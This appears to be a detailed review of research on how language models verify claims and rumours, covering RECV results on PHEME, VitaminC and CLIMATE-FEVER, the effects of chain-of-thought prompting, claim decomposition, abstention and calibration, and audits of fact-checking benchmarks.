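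Worked examples can make a model favour one verdict as well as teach it the task. Aarnes and Setty gave Qwen3-8B one true and one false example before asking it about real claims that contain numbers. Among the answers their program could read, accuracy fell from 86% to 82% on true claims and rose from 94% to 95% on false ones, as the examples made the model slightly more likely to answer "false". They also made it much better at following the required format, cutting the share of unreadable answers from 10–18%, depending on the type of claim, to below 3%.

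*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) asked 16 models to judge statements without any evidence, using three prompt templates and several phrasings of the instructions, and found that minimal changes in wording could skew the results. A score from a single prompt therefore reflects both the model and the prompt. Studies that try several prompts, such as RECV, give a better idea of what a model can do.

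### The first ChatGPT study

The 2024 study by Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues is dated, but one of its tests is still useful. They gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the first public version of ChatGPT, 34 PHEME rumours that the journalists had left unverified. The model gave a firm "true" or "false" on 20 of them. It also gave verdicts on nonsense claims, so a confident verdict from this model did not show that the question had an answer.

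Twenty out of 34 is 59%, but with so few rumours the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. The label set may also have contributed, since a prompt that asks for "true" or "false" can lead the model to pick one. This kind of error matters more for rumours than for most other claims, because people usually ask about a rumour before anyone has settled it, when "unverified" is often the only correct answer.

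### How RECV sorts the ways of reasoning

RECV (Reasoning in Evidence-based Claim Verification) sorts claims by how a reader gets from the evidence to the label, to show which kinds of inference a model gets wrong.

In deductive cases, the conclusion follows directly from the evidence. The researchers' example comes from Dammartin-en-Goële, the town where the Charlie Hebdo suspects hid. A post reported that the schools had closed, that residents had to stay indoors and that the town was like a war zone. The news report described a school lockdown and an appeal to residents to stay inside, so the researchers count the post as deductively supported. Even this case requires a small inference, since the evidence they quote does not mention a war zone.

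In abductive cases the evidence is incomplete and the reader picks the most plausible explanation. One claim is that Pluto's climate change over 14 years is probably seasonal. The evidence describes Neptune's forty-year seasons and states that every planet has seasons. The gold label is "supported", on the hypothesis that Pluto's seasons resemble Neptune's.

Abduction means finding the hypotheses that best explain a set of observations. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues adopt a formal definition with a set of hypotheses φ, a set of observations σ, and a function ε that gives the observations each group of hypotheses would account for. In the Germanwings report, the observations are that a pilot knocked lightly on the cockpit door and later pounded on it. "He wanted a word with his colleague" would explain the knocking but hardly the pounding, while "he was locked out" explains both. Unlike a deductive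 conclusion, this one could be wrong even if every observation is accurate.

The researchers also considered induction, which generalises from cases to a rule, and analogy, but found only deduction and abduction in a trial set of 90 claims with evidence. They then drew 500 claim-evidence pairs from each of the three datasets, using automatic measures of similarity to find more of the rare abductive cases. They left out every unverified claim, so RECV can't test whether a model abstains when it should.

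Nine doctoral students in computer science labelled the pairs, three students to a dataset. Each student saw a claim, its evidence and its gold label, decided which kind of reasoning led to the label, and wrote a short explanation. All three students in a group labelled the same 100 pairs, and the researchers measured their agreement with Bennett's S, which for two labels is 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs on which two people agree. The scores were 0.75 for VitaminC, 0.67 for PHEMEPlus and 0.56 for CLIMATE-FEVER, which correspond to agreement on about 88%, 84% and 78% of the pairs. The two kinds of reasoning are therefore not always easy to tell apart, especially for climate claims, and some of the gold labels are doubtful.

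### What the models got wrong

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues tested Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic and GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI. They ran each model on every pair with five prompts, for a total of 15 runs per dataset. Two prompts asked only for a label, one zero-shot and one with worked examples. The other three asked for a reason first, and one of these added "Let's think step by step".

The table gives the share of wrong verdicts. The first error column shows the researchers' published averages. The next two columns can be compared directly because both average the zero-shot and worked-example prompts over the three models. In the first of these the model gives only a label, and in the second it gives a reason before the label. The last column shows the error rate from giving every claim in a row that row's more common label.

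| Dataset and kind of reasoning | Pairs | Published average | Label only | Reason first | Always the common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC, deductive | 471 | 10% | 11% | 9% | 42% |
| VitaminC, abductive | 29 | 32% | 31% | 33% | 38% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER, deductive | 398 | 16% | 11% | 15% | 32% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER, abductive | 102 | 49% | 31% | 46% | 14% |
| PHEMEPlus, deductive | 464 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 28% |
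| PHEMEPlus, abductive | 36 | 45% | 43% | 46% | 39% |

Across all 15 CLIMATE-FEVER runs, the average error rate is about 14% for deductive claims and 42% for abductive ones. The published averages are higher and closely match the nine runs in which the models wrote reasons. Even with the corrected averages, the models made two to three times as many mistakes on abductive claims as on deductive ones in every dataset.

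The last column makes the abductive results look even worse. On CLIMATE-FEVER, answering "supported" every time would have been wrong on 14% of the abductive claims, and none of the 15 runs had an error rate below 20%. On PHEMEPlus, the best runs only equalled the fixed answer. The samples are small, and a single claim moves the PHEMEPlus figure by almost three points, but the results show no clear sign of skill at abduction.

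On the abductive claims in CLIMATE-FEVER, the models erred mostly by refuting claims that the evidence supports. When they gave a reason first, they got about 47 of the 102 claims wrong on average. Only 14 of the claims have the gold label "refuted", so at most 14 of the mistakes can be wrong supports, and at least 33 must be wrong refutations. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues attribute this to models' reluctance to commit themselves when the evidence is incomplete. The label set probably made it worse, because it has no "not enough information" option. Many careful readers would want that option when given evidence about Neptune for a claim about Pluto, and without it a model may choose "refutes" as the nearest label.

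This is a serious fault in rumour checking. Early evidence about a true rumour is usually incomplete, so a model that treats "not yet proved" as "refuted" will label true rumours false.

Even on PHEMEPlus's deductive claims, the error rate was twice VitaminC's, and no prompt was consistently better than the others. The highest macro-F1 was 0.76, from Claude 3 Sonnet with worked examples and no written reasons. That run got about 400 of the 500 rumours right, while answering "supported" every time would have got 358 right. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues think the task was hard partly because the news articles were long, as the models tended to rely on one detail of the post or article and miss how the rest fitted together. PHEMEPlus's date limit, which excludes later corrections, may also contribute.

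### When asking for reasons helps

Asking for a reason first lowered the error rate on VitaminC's deductive claims from 11% to 9%, or about nine fewer errors in 471 claims. On PHEMEPlus it made no difference to deductive claims on average, though GPT-4o did slightly better and Claude 3 Sonnet did worse. On CLIMATE-FEVER it raised the error rate for every model with every prompt. The worst case was GPT-4 with a zero-shot prompt, whose error rate on abductive claims rose from 21% to 47%.

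The difference in evidence may explain both results. VitaminC's evidence is a single sentence, and the question is often whether one figure is larger than another, so a written comparison is nearly enough to reach a verdict. CLIMATE-FEVER's evidence is several sentences that bear on the claim only indirectly. A one-sentence reason has to leave most of them out, and the model then bases its label on that reason instead of the evidence. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues also noticed that models seldom hedge their reasons. On abductive claims, the models wrote flat assertions where a person would have written "probably", and then based their verdicts on those assertions.

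The researchers give a more general explanation. They note that other studies have found chain-of-thought prompts useful mainly for mathematics and code, and suggest that a model can take diverging paths when it reasons at length. The RECV results don't show which of these explanations is right, because the benchmark does not vary the length of the reason or the number of evidence sentences separately.

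### How good the reasons are

People who use an automated verdict usually want to know the reasons for it, and Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues checked whether the models' reasons were good. They drew 100 pairs from each dataset, choosing only pairs that at least three runs had got wrong, and compared the models' reasons with those the students had written.

The comparison used a program that estimates how likely one sentence is to contradict another. For a human explanation A and a model's explanation B, the score is the average of 1 − p(contradiction) over every pair of sentences, one from A and one from B. If the student wrote one sentence and the model wrote two, and the estimated chances of contradiction are 0.1 and 0.5, the score is (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.7. The models mostly scored between 0.81 and 0.94, and GPT-4o with "Let's think step by step" did best overall.

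Those scores are high, but the measure rewards a reason for not contradicting the student's, so a vague or irrelevant sentence can do well. Reasons usually agreed less with the human ones when the verdict was wrong. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's reasons on CLIMATE-FEVER scored 0.96 when its verdict was right and 0.75 when it was wrong, and on PHEMEPlus 0.89 and 0.72. For Claude 3 Sonnet on CLIMATE-FEVER, there was sometimes no gap. Reasons for wrong verdicts still often scored above 0.75, so a reader can't rely on a poor explanation to spot a wrong verdict.

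The researchers also read the models' reasons and sorted their mistakes by type. On VitaminC's deductive claims, most errors came from relying on prior beliefs or considering only part of the claim and evidence. On CLIMATE-FEVER, models missed facts that the evidence only implied, or the order in which things happened. On PHEMEPlus, the common mistake was focusing too much on single details.

### Why a reason need not be the cause

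The reason a model writes for its verdict may not describe how it reached that verdict. After reading the claim and the evidence, the model may already be strongly inclined towards "refutes" and then write a reason to suit that label. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues asked for the reason and the label in the same answer to reduce this risk, but they still advise readers to treat the reason as "a plausible post-hoc explanation generated by the model".

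Their results do show that writing a reason affects the verdict, since asking for one raised GPT-4's errors on abductive climate claims from 21% to 47%. But the stated reason may not be what decided the verdict, because the written sentence could sway it through its tone or a single word.

Bilal and colleagues tried to test the link directly in a different kind of system. They trained a classifier on PHEME threads, using each post, its replies and their stances as input. It matched the best earlier model, with a macro-F1 of 0.434 on events that were not in its training data. They then estimated how strongly each reply had pushed the classifier towards its verdict, and had another model summarise the most influential replies as an explanation of that verdict.

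To check the explanations, they showed ChatGPT the rumour from each of 1,233 threads, with its summary and the four options described earlier. An explanation counted as faithful if it pointed to the verdict the classifier had given. With one of the two methods they tried for choosing the most influential quarter of the replies, the summaries were faithful in 30% of cases, pointed to a different verdict in 47% and pointed to none in 24%. The best single reply did much worse, because most replies are too short to support a verdict.

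ChatGPT judged the explanations, so some of the mismatches may be its own errors, although the researchers found that it agreed reasonably well with human judges. The result is still a warning, because the explanations came from the same replies that had influenced the classifier, yet about half of them did not match its verdict. A chatbot that writes its verdict and its reason together will rarely show such a mismatch, but that agreement is easy to produce and is weak evidence of how the model decided.

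### Newer models and changed numbers

Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by late 2026, so their RECV scores are not good estimates of how current systems would perform. The best recent evidence on VitaminC comes from Aarnes and Setty's October 2026 study of changed numbers, which used 11,887 test items, including 5,227 contrastive pairs.

Without extra training, Qwen3-8B scored 91% there, about the same as GPT-4's best run on RECV's VitaminC claims, though the two sets of claims are different. Much of the remaining error came from formatting rather than reading, because the model gave no verdict in the required form on 704 items and each counted as a mistake. When its verdict was readable, it was right 96.7% of the time. The researchers had switched on its built-in thinking mode, so it also wrote several hundred words or word fragments of reasoning on each item. With such models,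 researchers no longer have to choose between a label and a reason.

Aarnes and Setty gave a copy of the model extra training on claims whose numbers they had altered, so that it would notice false figures. It was 97.7% accurate on true claims that the alterations had made false. Its accuracy fell to 78% on VitaminC, where the claim stays the same and the evidence changes, and it judged both versions of the evidence correctly in only 54% of the pairs. For example, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for the claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. The model had learned to check whether two numbers were close and ignored the words "more than".

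Changing the prompt did not fix this. Telling the model to extract and compare the numbers step by step lowered the share of correct pairs to 46%. A prompt that described the exact mistake raised it to 69%, still well below the untrained model's 84%. Under every prompt the retrained model gave only a verdict, with no steps, although the prompts clearly changed which verdict it gave. Training on VitaminC's own edits worked much better. A model trained on both kinds of change got 98% on each test.

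The same study tested stronger models, but on a different dataset, QuanTemp, which consists of real claims containing numbers, each with a long passage of evidence. GPT-5.4 Pro labelled 95% of the false claims correctly but only 78% of the true ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91% and 75%. Both models called more than a fifth of the true claims false, even though they were given the evidence. Much older models showed the same tendency on the abductive claims in RECV.

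Aarnes and Setty then made the true claims false by altering their numbers. For example, they changed a claim that US unemployment fell to 3.5% in February 2020 to say six percent, while the evidence still gave 3.5%. GPT-5.4 Pro spotted 74% of the altered claims. It caught 90% of those in which a random number replaced the real one, but only 39% of those in which the sign was flipped, so that a gain of 5% became a loss. It caught just 17% of those in which a row of hash signs replaced the number. These claims are arguably incomplete rather than false, and without them the average would be about 87%. The 2026 study builds on the list of alterations in *NumPert* (2025), in which the same pair compared zero-shot prompts, prompts with two worked examples and a prompt that showed each kind of alteration.

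The sign-flip result is probably the most worrying for a person checking a rumour, although it rests on only 52 claims. Early reports often get the direction of a change wrong, and a post that reports a fall as a rise shares almost every word with the correct version.

Aarnes and Setty did not run GPT-5.4 Pro or Gemini on VitaminC. *R2VC* (2026) reports VitaminC results for several language models, as part of a system that can search millions of paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Its scores are hard to compare with those above, because searching a later copy of Wikipedia may return the edited wording when the item's label is based on the old wording.

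There is less recent evidence on PHEME. The 2026 figures in *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* concern only whether a post is a rumour, and the study of truthful evidence uses PHEME's posts to answer a different question. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) adds sub-claims to PHEME and PHEMEPlus to test what happens when a system splits a rumour into parts. No group appears to have published plain verdict scores on PHEMEPlus for the strongest models of 2026. Those models probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did, because small open models have already reached its level on short evidence, but it is unknown how much better they are at judging a messy post against an incomplete early news report.

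## Laboratory tests: splitting a rumour into parts and leaving some unresolved

When models misjudged PHEMEPlus rumours in the RECV benchmark, they had often relied on one detail and missed how the rest fitted together. Some researchers try to prevent this by splitting a post into sub-claims, having a model judge each one separately, and combining the verdicts. Splitting also lets a system leave one part of a rumour unresolved while it settles the others, which is useful in breaking news, when reporters learn some facts hours before the rest.

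### From one post to several verdicts

On the day of the Germanwings crash, a Twitter user posted that an Airbus carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The post contains at least four claims, about the crash, its location, the number of people and the route. Researchers usually split such a post by prompting a language model to rewrite it as short statements with one fact each. Every statement has to make sense alone, so "carrying 148 people" becomes "The jet was carrying 148 people". *VeriTrail* (2025), a system for checking text written by language models, keeps splitting each statement until the splitter produces no smaller ones.

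Suppose the user had also blamed a technical fault. The table gives hand-assigned verdicts on three parts of this altered post, based on news reports that Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues matched to the real post in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A Germanwings jet crashed in southern France | The airline placed the crash in the Alps, near the town of Digne | Supported |
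| The jet was carrying 148 people | It had 144 passengers and six crew | Refuted |
| A technical fault caused the crash | That night there was "still little clue" to the cause | Not enough information |

Investigators later concluded that the co-pilot had crashed the plane on purpose, so the last sub-claim was false, but nothing in these reports refutes it. Models can get this kind of case wrong. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, needed an explicit rule to stop a model judge from treating evidence that does not mention a claim as evidence against it.

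The system then has to turn three verdicts into one. *CREDENCE* (2026), a method for splitting claims, describes a strict rule in which a claim is refuted if any part is refuted. If no part is refuted but at least one is unresolved, the answer is "not enough information". The claim is supported only if every part is. This rule labels the altered post as refuted, and a reader who saw only that label might think that no plane had crashed. A majority vote gives no answer here, because each part has a different label. A journalist would probably weigh the parts by importance and report that the crash is confirmed, the number slightly wrong and the cause unknown, which no single label can convey.

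When a model judges a whole claim at once, strong evidence for two parts can lead it to overlook the evidence against another. The strict rule guards against this error, which a majority vote would repeat. But the rule does not always match the gold labels. PHEME labels the real post "true", although one of its four parts is false. Akhter and colleagues defend the label, arguing that an early post can be slightly wrong about numbers and still be right about what matters. RECV, however, labelled a post with the same wrong number "refuted".

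### How errors spread

Splitting a rumour gives a system more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a true rumour has three parts, and a model wrongly refutes a true part one time in ten. Under the strict rule, one wrong refutation is enough to refute the whole rumour, so if the errors are independent, the system refutes 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of such rumours. If the model abstained in those cases instead, the verdict would be "not enough information", which is unhelpful but not false. But when a rumour has one false part and the model abstains on it, the system fails to refute the rumour.

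*Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that a bad split can also lead a system to the wrong verdict, even if it judges every part correctly. *QuanTemp* (2024), which introduced the dataset of numerical claims mentioned above, found that some claims were split so finely that the pieces misled the system, while others needed splitting but were left whole.

Studies disagree about whether splitting helps, as Hu, Long and Wang (2024) observe in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. *QuanTemp* reports that splitting claims improved macro-F1 on numerical claims by 31.6%. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting lowered performance on numerical claims, mainly because some sub-questions drew the model towards side issues. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4, at two to four times the cost.

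Better splitting may improve verification. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small model to write sub-claims that suit the model that checks them. This approach reached an average macro-F1 of 71.75%, between 2 and 6 points above other ways of splitting. That comparison does not show how much splitting helps compared with judging the claim whole.

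### A test on 399 PHEME rumours

Akhter and colleagues suspected that the disagreement arose because most studies had not controlled for whether each sub-claim has its own evidence and whether its label is correct. To test this, they selected 399 of the 1,972 real rumours in PHEMEPlus, keeping the longer posts based on the number of verbs and sentences. An older OpenAI model split these into 1,169 sub-claims, about three per rumour, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

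Three doctoral students then read the news articles for each rumour. They labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified based only on the articles, and marked the sentences that justified the label. On a shared sample of 300 sub-claims, their agreement on Bennett's S was 0.81. This corresponds to raw agreement of about 87%, if chance agreement is calculated as random choice among the three labels.

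The paper's formula limits the evidence to documents published no later than the rumour, but its description of the data allows articles published within two days of the event. Some of the reports matched to the Germanwings post must be later than the post, because they mention rescue workers stopping for the night and the post begins with "BREAKING".

Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, judged the rumours. C stands for the rumour and E for all its evidence. The sub-claims are s₁, s₂ and so on, their labels are y₁, y₂ and so on, and the sentences that bear on each sub-claim are E₁, E₂ and so on. The researchers compared three arrangements of the prompt.

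- Whole rumour: C, E
- Repeated evidence: C, (s₁, E, y₁), (s₂, E, y₂), …
- Aligned evidence: C, (s₁, E₁, y₁), (s₂, E₂, y₂), …

They also ran the last two without labels, and with labels that a model had predicted. In every case Qwen3-14B had to answer "true" or "false" for the whole rumour. The researchers left out the 125 rumours whose gold label is "unverified", leaving 274. Judging the whole rumour at once gave a macro-F1 of 0.56. The table shows the scores with sub-claims.

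| Labels attached to the sub-claims | Repeated evidence | Aligned evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| No labels | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Predicted by a graph neural network | 0.44 | 0.58 |

With correct labels and aligned evidence, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.63, and the model corrected about two of its earlier mistakes for each new one it made. Repeating all the evidence raised the score only to 0.59, which could be chance. Aligned evidence without labels did slightly worse than not splitting the rumour.

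Even the best score is modest, as the model often misjudged the whole rumour despite having the right answer for every part. One reason may be that the students labelled the parts from early articles, while the journalists labelled the whole rumour by how they thought the story had turned out. Another is that a true rumour can contain a false part, as the Germanwings post does.

The scores with predicted labels are closest to real use. When Qwen3-14B labelled the sub-claims itself and the prompt repeated all the evidence, macro-F1 fell to 0.43, little better than the 0.41 from answering "true" every time. With aligned evidence, macro-F1 fell much less, but people had selected that evidence by hand, which a working system would have to do itself. The predicted-label scores appear to come from a test portion with only about 55 true or false rumours, and they varied considerably between runs,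 so the comparison with 0.56 is approximate.

Results were similar on two other datasets. These have no hand-picked evidence for each part, so Akhter and colleagues could test only repeated evidence without labels. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, a collection covering many subjects, splitting lowered macro-F1 from 0.76 to 0.69, and the model made about 20 new mistakes for each one it corrected. On 163 claims from COVID-Fact, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.73, a difference that chance could explain.

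### A cautious labeller and a bold one

The graph neural network in the table is a smaller program that the researchers trained on PHEME, not a language model that answers prompts. It reads the post, its replies and the news articles as a network of linked texts, and it abstains much more often than Qwen3-14B. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Akhter and colleagues report for 240 test sub-claims, of which 168 count as settled (true or false) and 72 as unverified.

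| | Qwen3-14B | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 38 (16%) | 84 (35%) |
| Gave a firm label to a settled sub-claim | 144 of 168 | 112 of 168 |
| Firm labels on settled sub-claims that were right | 93 (65%) | 70 (63%) |
| False sub-claims correctly refuted | 16 of 51 | 2 of 51 |
| Other sub-claims wrongly refuted | 42 | 11 |

Because the network tends to abstain, it wrongly refuted only 11 sub-claims, compared with 42 for Qwen3-14B. A wrong refutation is the error most likely to make the verdict on a true rumour wrong. An abstention lets the next step decide from the evidence. But the network missed 49 of the 51 false sub-claims, so it would be a poor tool for catching false rumours.

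The network abstained on 39% of the unverified sub-claims and 33% of the settled ones, compared with 19% and 14% for Qwen3-14B. Neither model could reliably tell which questions were open. The network mainly answered less often, with no gain in accuracy when it did answer.

These counts may be unreliable, because they imply 51 false sub-claims in the test, while the paper's own summary of the labels implies about 21. The researchers may have scored this comparison against a different set of labels. The paper's scores also don't fully support its conclusion that abstention "significantly reduces error propagation". With either arrangement of evidence, the two sets of predicted labels led to nearly the same macro-F1 for the whole rumour. The network was clearly worse at labelling sub-claims (a macro-F1 of 0.46 against 0.57), but its labels did not make the final verdict less accurate, and its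 abstentions are a plausible reason.

### Coverage and accuracy

Tests that let a system leave claims unresolved need two scores. Coverage is the share of claims on which the system gives a firm verdict, and selective accuracy is the share of those verdicts that are right. Neither score is very informative alone, because a system can usually raise its selective accuracy by answering only the easiest claims.

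Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, used 95 claims to test a system that may answer "uncertain", using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with search tools. It abstained on six claims (93.7% coverage) and got 87 of the other 89 right (97.8% selective accuracy). The same model with plain web search answered all 95 and got 93 right (97.9%). The test was so easy for plain search that abstention had almost no errors to prevent. Because plain search made only two mistakes, it must have been right on at least four of the six claims that the cautious system declined.

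On harder claims, the trade-off between giving more firm verdicts and getting a higher share of them right is clearer. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave models 300 AVeriTeC claims with the fact-checkers' evidence mixed with unrelated passages. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 gave 203 firm verdicts, of which 75% were right. A version three times the size gave 146, of which 81% were right. Including correct abstentions, the small model was right on 186 claims and the larger one on 156.

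The larger model's caution affected almost only true claims. Both models correctly refuted about 70% of the false claims, but the larger model correctly labelled only 44 of the 105 supported claims, while the small one correctly labelled 72. One claim named two men who were jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but not the names, so the larger model answered "not enough information". The small model labelled the claim as supported, as the fact-checkers had.

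Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the relevant evidence, leaving only unrelated passages. The small model still gave a firm verdict on 43 claims (14%) and the larger one on 21 (7%). Most of these verdicts agreed with the gold label, perhaps because the models remembered the facts or some passages happened to help, but others had no basis. A system that used several copies of the small model refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, citing a passage about a prank website called React 365.

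The larger model was thus less likely to answer both when it had no evidence and when the evidence was good. The researchers conclude that their models differed in how readily they decided, and that neither distinguished between the two situations. The researchers had developed their prompt on the small model and switched off written reasoning, so another set-up might favour the larger one.

### Confidence as a signal

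A system could also abstain whenever its confidence is low. This works only if its confidence is calibrated, so that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Researchers measure calibration error by grouping verdicts by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Yang's abstaining system had an error of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for plain search, so the option to abstain did not improve calibration.

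Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested a confidence threshold on 285 difficult AVeriTeC claims. The correct label for 185 of them was "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". A panel of three language models gave 113 firm verdicts, of which 78 were right. Accepting only verdicts with an average confidence of at least 0.90 removed 18 wrong verdicts and 13 right ones, leaving 82. Selective accuracy rose from 69% to 79%, and coverage fell from 40% to 29%.

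The threshold could not do better because the panel was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Its average confidence was 0.93 on correct firm verdicts and 0.90 on firm verdicts where the evidence conflicted. The panel refuted the claim that face masks cause hypoxia with a confidence of 0.96, although the evidence included an exception for some patients with lung disease. *Veri-R1* (2025) found that in smaller models, higher confidence went with higher accuracy for "supported" and "refuted", but not for "not enough information".

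Newer models still give firm verdicts too often, as GPT-3.5 did on unverified PHEME rumours. Xu tested four of them on 150 claims with conflicting evidence. With a prompt that explained the "conflicting" label in detail, with three examples, the models still answered "supported" or "refuted" on 21% to 48% of the claims. With a prompt that only listed the four labels and briefly defined each, they did so on 59% to 64%. On 35 claims that lacked enough evidence, the models gave firm verdicts on 9% to 29% with the detailed prompt.

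Only some of these errors occurred because the model failed to see the conflict. When Xu asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in a separate conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, it answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a firm verdict. Making the model list the evidence on each side before its verdict corrected 24 of the 44, but the model also called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. Two people who reviewed 20 of the claims chose the same label for only ten, so the gold labels are uncertain and some of the firm verdicts may be defensible.

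The way a system combines evidence can also leave it almost unable to abstain. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested an older kind of classifier that scores each sentence of evidence separately. The classifier compared only support with contradiction when combining the scores, so it recognised 5% of the claims that lacked enough evidence. In one case it answered "support" although 97% of the total weight was neutral. Three language models classified that claim correctly.

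Test builders create "not enough information" items in different ways, such as deleting a sentence or supplying an unrelated passage. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained classifiers and a language model on items that such shortcuts made easy to spot, and found that they then failed to recognise other kinds of insufficient evidence. A model that abstains well on VitaminC may therefore not do so on PHEME's unverified rumours.

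## Audits of the benchmarks: what a score does and does not show

A classifier that learns to spot artificially missing evidence can do well on an abstention test and still misjudge real rumours. Several groups have looked for similar faults in whole benchmarks by examining which skills the items require, how much scores depend on the set-up, and whether the gold labels are right.

### Most items need only one matching passage

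In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines nine datasets of claims and documents. PHEME and VitaminC are not among them, but they involve the same task of deciding whether a text supports a claim. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write out its reasoning and a yes-or-no verdict for 30,400 examples. They kept the 24,100 in which the verdict matched the gold label, read a sample of 1,000, and sorted the reasoning into six types.

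Direct extraction was by far the most common type of reasoning. The model finds a passage that states or contradicts the claim, and quotes or paraphrases it. One medical claim in the sample repeats a sentence of its document word for word. Far fewer items required the model to combine several passages. In one, it had to read a series of restaurant reviews to decide whether customers disliked the food. Step-by-step checking was rarer still, at no more than about 0.9% of items in any dataset. The mix also varies widely between datasets. About half the items in AggreFact-CNN require the model to combine information, so an average over all nine datasets mixes quite different tests.

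The exact share of direct extraction is unclear. The researchers count 27,988 cases, more than the 24,100 examples they kept, so they probably put some examples under several types or included some they had discarded. Their filter also favours easy items, because it removed the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the gold label. Many of those probably need several reasoning steps. Even so, RECV has a related imbalance. Its labellers classed 464 of the 500 PHEMEPlus rumours as deductive, so a model could fail on every abductive rumour and still get 93% right.

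Rao and Callison-Burch then trained a very small model on the reasoning they had collected and studied its mistakes. On the general claims, its most common error was to accept a claim because it shared words with the document. On scientific claims, it was too cautious, which caused 41% of its errors. For example, it rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention the number of genomes. In practice, this caution produces wrong refutations, which the larger models also made on RECV's climate claims.

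### The same claims under different conditions

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, kept the claims fixed and varied what they gave the model alongside them. They started with 85 questions based on misleading posts from Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. For each question they collected answers from two of eleven language models, and another model split the answers into 1,913 claims.

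Three professional annotators judged each claim against up to ten web pages. The pages came from a list of 1,397 approved domains, which left out two fact-checking sites to reduce the risk that a page would give away the verdict. The answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, so the researchers recorded the date for which each label holds. The annotators also marked whether a claim answers the question directly or adds a side detail.

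The researchers then tested four small open Japanese models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on the 1,738 claims that evidence could settle or leave open. The table shows their macro-F1 scores.

| What the model saw with the claim | Four open models | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.444–0.490 | 0.549 | 0.600 |
| The passage that the annotators quoted | 0.691–0.752 | 0.770 | 0.753 |
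| A long extract from the page containing that passage | 0.569–0.670 | 0.701 | 0.718 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages, one containing the passage | 0.458–0.624 | 0.700 | 0.705 |
| The quoted passage, the date, the question and the whole answer | 0.334–0.370 | 0.714 | 0.750 |

The six models score within 0.08 of each other when they are given the deciding passage, but the gap between the best and the worst grows to 0.25 when they have to find it among several pages. VitaminC supplies only the deciding sentence, so it would probably give these models similar scores even though some are much worse at choosing a source.

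The last row shows that the open models also treated the answer as evidence for the claim, despite an instruction to use the question and answer only to work out what the claim referred to. LLM-jp-4, for example, labelled 54% of the claims "supported" when it was given only the claim and the passage, and 93% when it was also given the question and answer. A model that reads a whole social media post before judging one claim in it could make the same mistake.

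Average scores also hid errors on the most important claims. With a long extract as evidence, Sonnet 5 got 77% of the side details right but only 67% of the claims that answered the question directly. All six models did worse on the direct answers, though the difference was statistically significant for only three. Side details outnumber direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, so the overall score mostly reflects the side details.

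Under one debatable labelling rule, if one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and the other two found nothing, the claim took that annotator's label. This makes sense when evidence is hard to find, but it gives one person's reading a lot of weight. Two other people relabelled 50 claims and agreed with the original label on 94% of them. But they worked from the passages the original annotators had chosen, so the check could not show whether better sources existed.

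### Contamination

The training data for language models almost certainly includes many of VitaminC's Wikipedia sentences and coverage of PHEME's news events. A model could therefore get a verdict right because the outcome was in its training data, and its score would then be a poor predictor of its accuracy on new rumours.

Hiding the names in a claim is one way to test whether a model judges the claim by its content or relies on remembering the story. If it judges only by content, its verdicts should hardly change. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) applied this test to 2,554 claims, of which 819 were true. With the names hidden, the main model's accuracy was 67.8%, almost the same as the 67.9% from answering "refuted" every time. The harm from hiding the names appeared only when the researchers looked at true and false claims separately. A second model recognised 27.7% of the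 true claims with the names visible and 3.9% with them hidden. It lost about 195 correct answers on true claims, but gained enough on false claims to mask the loss in its overall accuracy.

Hiding names also removes information, which could lower a model's score even if it remembered nothing about the claims. The researchers therefore ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims had been settled. It recognised more of the true claims with the names hidden than with them shown. This supports the memory explanation, but GPT-2-XL is so much weaker than current models that it may have made little use of the names anyway.

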